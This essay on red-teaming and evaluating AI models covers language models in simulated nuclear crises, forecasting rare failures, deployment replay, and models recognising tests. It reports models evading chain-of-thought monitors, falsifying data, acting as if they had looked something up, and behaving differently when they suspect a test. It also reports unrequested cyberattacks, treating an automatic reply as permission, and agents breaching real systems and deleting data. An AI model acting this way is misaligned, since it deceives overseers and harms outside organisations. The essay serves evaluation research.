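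Defence agencies have started to red-team their own AI. In 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called SABER to build a team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems and assess how well they hold up in operation. In January that year, the Pentagon's AI office reported on a trial in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts looked for faults in three language models that the military might use in medicine. They found over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. Developers can work through these findings, but the trial doesn't show how often a doctor would get a harmful answer.

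### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Officials might use a language model to summarise intelligence or suggest options in a crisis, so researchers have tested what models recommend in simulated crises. Nobody seriously proposes to let a model launch nuclear weapons, and Lin calls the idea of giving ChatGPT the launch codes a misleading caricature.

In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five off-the-shelf models made decisions for countries in a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five initially escalated, at times that followed no clear pattern. Violent and nuclear actions were rare but occurred with most of the models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that no current method can verify whether an advanced model's military decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation.

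In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The action didn't have to match the signal. They had 30 possible actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total.

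In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Three games ended in full-scale nuclear war. In two of these, the model had chosen a less extreme action, but a rule that simulated accidents escalated it to full-scale war. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender.

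GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario.

The 95% is the share of games with at least one use of nuclear weapons, and an average game had about 31 decisions (329 turns × 2 players / 21 games). If each decision had an independent 9% chance of nuclear use, about 95% of games would include at least one use. News coverage such as Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) can make the 95% sound like a failure rate for each decision.

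In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions instead. They wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and varied the countries and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were recommendations to threaten, and every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers.

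If the chance were 2% per decision, 31 independent decisions would still include nuclear use about 47% of the time. So part of the gap between the studies' headline figures comes from how each one counted. The studies also used different models, scenarios and lists of options.

Jensen and colleagues found that models often contradicted themselves. Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, even though nothing but the order of the options changed. For 24% of the prompts, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Consistent answers weren't always more cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

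The choice of country mattered more than the wording. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a small sample of answers, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and raising the option of a nuclear strike increased the rate by at most about eight percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only three of the eight models. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

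### Do the games predict real advice?

The games show that some models will recommend nuclear threats or nuclear use in some set-ups. Nobody knows how often they would do so in a real crisis, because there are no real cases to compare with the games.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide evidence about models but little about how people behave in a crisis. They suspect that the models escalate because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Private discussions, in which officials may be more doubtful, rarely become training data. This explanation is plausible but hard to check because developers don't disclose what data they use. It is also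 not very reassuring, since a model trained on such one-sided sources may give biased advice.

The games also differ from advising. Payne's models played leaders in a contest that one side would win, whereas an official might ask a model for a list of options and their risks. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that such abstract games are of limited use for understanding real escalation and proposes concrete scenarios, such as a conflict over Taiwan in 2030. Fixed lists of answers are another limitation. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, often to combine options or attach conditions to them.

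*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that simple interventions reduced escalation and the variation between answers. The alarm over the earlier games may therefore be overstated. But if small changes to the set-up can make a model more cautious, other small changes might make it less cautious. Testers would therefore have to examine the exact system that officials use, including its instructions, documents and tools.

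Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their scenarios, so they can't say whether experts would have been more cautious or more consistent than the models. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Past crises are a poor substitute for human answers, because a model's training data probably includes how the Cuban missile crisis ended, for example.

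The effect of bad advice also depends on whether anyone follows it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public. It finds that the military group is less prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. So training may help, but the study warns that official procedures could still direct officers to rely on AI more than its accuracy justifies.

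Exercises with people can test this more directly. *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a war game at George Mason University's National Security Institute in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced a Russian side run by ChatGPT. The model had to make one national decision per turn and weigh its goals against the risk of escalation. A similar exercise could make the model an adviser instead and record when officers accepted its suggestions. Organisers would have to run the exercise many times with different officers to estimate how often they do so.

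### Getting more out of a red team

A red team's results are more valuable if the team is independent of the people whose work it tests. Roth told the Senate that the response to his office's airport tests illustrated the value of independent oversight. An internal team knows the system better and can work faster, so it is useful to have both internal and independent teams.

Before they start, testers and developers should agree on a threat model: who the attacker is, what she knows, which parts of the system she can reach and what counts as success. The team should then record every attempt, including failed ones, and the hours and tools used. "Five specialists with full access found nothing in 2,000 hours" is much better evidence than "the red team found nothing". It still doesn't give a failure rate, but readers can judge whether a real attacker would try harder.

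Repeated trials matter when a system's answers vary. If a model gives a dangerous answer 5% of the time, a tester who asks once has a 95% chance of missing it, and one who asks five times still has a 77% chance. A tester has to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Jensen and colleagues also recommend changing the order of the options and reporting how often the answers agree.

Two teams working separately can estimate how many faults remain. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, and five of them are the same. The first team found a third of the second team's faults. If it also found a third of all faults, there are about 60 in total. Together the teams have found 30, so about 30 remain. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the teams search independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. Teams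 with the same training tend to find the same faults, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out faults that neither team could ever find.

After the engineers make repairs, the red team should repeat its old attacks and then try new ones. If the old attacks fail, the engineers may have fixed the underlying weakness, or they may have blocked only those inputs. A developer can also train a model on the examples the red team reported. Testers can guard against this by holding back some of their attacks, but an attack no longer serves this purpose once the developers have seen it.

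## Are general-purpose AI models more like the car or the warning system?

Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose AI models such as ChatGPT, so common errors show up far faster than they do in a robotaxi fleet. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that in about 35 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4, a model from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had looked something up. Measuring such a rate to within 20% takes 96 failures, which a service that gives a billion responses a day would produce in about 24 seconds. A fleet of 100 cars would need 400 years to measure its rate of deaths as precisely.

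Other failures may be unacceptable even once. A model might help someone make a chemical weapon, or it might break into a computer system that nobody asked it to attack. Developers can't wait for such failures to happen in use and then correct them, so here the model is closer to the warning system. The table applies the four conditions for learning from real use to both kinds of failure, and its entries are judgements.

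| Condition | Everyday errors | Rare, severe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Occurs often enough? | Yes, often within minutes | Perhaps only after very wide use |
| Survivable and correctable? | Mostly | Not always |
| Truth known afterwards? | If someone checks the answer | If a monitor or a victim notices |
| Future like the past? | Mostly | Doubtful, because new models can do new things |

### What a million clean prompts allow

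Suppose a developer tries a million test prompts and the model never fails. By the 3/n rule, she can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than three prompts in a million. At that rate, the model could still fail about 3,000 times in a billion similar prompts. To show that the failure rate is below one in a billion, she would need three billion prompts without a failure, and a person or a program would have to judge every answer correctly.

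Most safety tests are much smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts their usual size at hundreds to thousands of prompts, while models in use process billions a day. A model that passes a test of 1,000 prompts without a failure could still fail on up to three million prompts in a billion.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, try to get more information out of each prompt. A test normally records whether one answer was harmful. But a model's answers vary, and a prompt it refuses in the test may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers, or calculate the chance of one particular harmful answer from the probabilities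 the model assigns to each word.

Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and these rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. If only one prompt in n has an elicitation probability of p or more, then approximately:

log(1/p) = c × n^(−k)

The developer estimates c and k from the ten worst prompts in her test. Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). Looking at prompts ten times rarer has cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of about one in 460, and one prompt in 100,000 will have a chance of about one in 60. Someone who found that last prompt could get the harmful answer within an afternoon, even though the test never produced that answer.

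To check the method, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each one, they had a model write 100,000 prompts meant to elicit instructions for making it. They then used small samples of prompts to forecast how bad the worst prompt would be in much larger samples. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

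Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence.

The largest deployments in these experiments were about 1,000 times the size of the test, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think their method could do this, but nobody has checked it at that scale. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working, and a forecast based on past attacks doesn't account for that.

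### Replaying real use before release

Waymo tests new driving software on logs of old journeys, and OpenAI does something similar with old conversations. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details from real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading program then counted the bad replies. The recorded user can't react to the new reply, just as the traffic in a replayed drive can't react to the car, but this doesn't matter because the model writes only one reply per conversation.

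They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed the predictions before looking at the real figures.

Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Replay's predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including eight of the 11 whose rates had changed a lot. Assuming no change worked well because many rates hardly moved, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn about the next model from use of the last one.

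Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for the calculator trick. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They trace most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live service, and estimate that without these the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The problem can probably be fixed, but a developer with 20 forecasts before a release can't tell which one is badly wrong.

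Replay can also miss rare failures because it covers a limited number of conversations. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. In a billion real conversations, it would happen about 100 times. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 could be expected to find only those that occur in at least 0.003% of replies, or 30,000 in a billion.

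Outside researchers usually can't do this work with the best data because the conversations are private, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of older chats. The typical error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the replays correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time.

Past tasks are harder to replay when a model works as an agent, running commands and changing files, because the files and networks have since changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff, with another model simulating the computer's responses. Researchers counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. GPT-6 Astra took 34 such actions, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol,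 took 73.

The difference is too large to be due to chance. Neither model took any action in the most severe category, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. With 54,218 tasks, the true rate of such actions could still be as high as 55 per million. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of the public.

### Releasing in stages

Developers can also limit how many people use a new model at first. Astra had to pass a set of behaviour tests before OpenAI's staff could use it as a coding agent, and a period of restricted use followed the tests. OpenAI monitored all internal work in which the model used tools, and the monitoring system alerted people who could stop the model. It extended similar monitoring to customers when it released Astra in September 2026.

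This resembles the way Waymo enters a city, but the steps are much larger. Suppose a developer expands use tenfold at each stage and no prompt has failed so far. By the 3/n rule, the next stage could still bring up to about 30 failures, whether the developer has seen a thousand prompts or a billion. If the next stage is only as large as everything before it, the limit drops to about three. Small steps therefore help a good deal when a failure does limited harm, but less when a single failure would be a disaster.

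The count also omits any failure that the monitor misses. OpenAI's monitors examine a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. According to OpenAI, Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than that of earlier models, and when testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

### When the model recognises the test

A car's brakes work the same way on a test track as on a street. The closest thing to an exception is the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which engineers had written software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A language model may recognise a test without anyone intending it to, and may then behave differently.

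Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified about 99% to 100% of the ordinary test records as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. The main clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. It classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

That experiment shows what a model can detect when asked, but mentions of being evaluated also appear in models' reasoning unprompted. In tests designed to tempt GPT-5.2 into deception, its reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

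Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate will be 5%. If it recognises 99%, the measured rate will be 0.1%, a hundredth of the true figure. Running more of the same tests would reduce the random error in the measured rate but would not correct the underestimate.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that, because Astra so often showed awareness of being tested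 and the testing time was so short, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

OpenAI draws a more favourable conclusion from its replayed coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the whole improvement. But the check can only remove cases in which the awareness appeared in written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra can do more than its predecessors without written reasoning.

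### The simulation of GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a less favourable result on September 28, 2026. It had built a simulation in which a model tries to solve a difficult cybersecurity exercise after earlier attempts have failed, and appears to have internet access left on by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out an unrequested attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did.

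Everything in the test was simulated, with other language models producing the internet's responses, so Astra could not reach a real system. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks. The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use. AISI designed the scenario around incidents involving earlier models, as a red team would, to find out whether the behaviour occurs at all.

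The instructions made a large difference. The system card, which OpenAI had published earlier that month, reports 60 attacks in 499 AISI test runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and two in 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. At the lower rate, an agent that companies run millions of times would still carry out thousands of attacks. Astra often asked for permission first, but it received only an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

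OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it behaves more as its developers and users intend. In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers gave both models extremely hard hacking exercises and placed an easier, forbidden target nearby. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55% of runs and Astra never did. But Astra did far worse than Sol in AISI's test, although both tests put the models under pressure in a cybersecurity exercise. A developer who had run only one of these tests would have been very confident about which model was better, but might have been wrong for the situation that matters.

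AISI considers Astra's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its result. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was fake, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has recognised that it is in a simulation where nobody can be hurt, the result means much less for real use. Recognising the test would then have made the model look worse than it is, the opposite of the usual worry. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting on real systems. AISI concluded that Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. In September it was still studying how much the model's suspicion of being in a simulation influenced its actions.

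### Tests that reached real systems

Testing on real systems could avoid the problem of simulation awareness, but several evaluations in 2026 showed how risky that is. In July, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, disclosed a breach by AI agents, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had come from one of its internal evaluations. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests.

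AISI had a similar incident while comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, AISI allowed internet access to bring the test closer to a human attacker's conditions, but did not explicitly tell the agents how they could and couldn't use it. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes AISI's view that the evidence gives "a mixed picture" of whether the agents believed they were in a test.

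Testers must choose how far to isolate an AI model from real systems. NORAD faced the same choice after the false alarm of 1979 and moved its tests to a separate centre. A model in a sealed simulation can't harm outsiders, but it may notice that the simulation isn't real. Adding connections to the outside can make the simulation more convincing, but each one is another way for a mistake to reach someone outside.

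### Gradual change and new abilities

The case for treating models like cars depends on gradual release. Williams and colleagues want developers to publish expected rates of misbehaviour before a release, then compare them with what happens in use. Each release would test the prediction method as well as the model, and a company whose predictions were repeatedly wrong would have to explain why. Many rates changed little from one GPT-5 model to the next, so experience with one version helped predict how the next would behave. Developers can also withdraw or correct a model within days, faster than Waymo repaired its school-bus fault.

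This argument is convincing for misbehaviour that is already common enough to measure. It is weaker when a new model can do things that the last one couldn't. A Waymo with new software still only drives, but a new language model may be able to carry out long tasks that its predecessor always failed, and the predecessor's record contains no examples of how a model behaves once it can do them. AISI calls the search for failures "that have not occurred in prior models" an urgent and open problem.

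A hacking test from December 2026 shows how quickly this can happen. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, only one generation older, never succeeded.

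Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network was small, no human defenders were watching it, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result doesn't show that these models could break into any well-defended company. But the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools in ways AISI had not seen in any of its earlier simulated networks.

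Developers have one advantage over missile-warning crews, because they can run the new model itself thousands of times before anyone else uses it. This works well for testing an ability. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into that network at least 78% of the time. It is much harder to find out whether a model would use such an ability unasked, because the tester has to create a situation that the model takes to be real.
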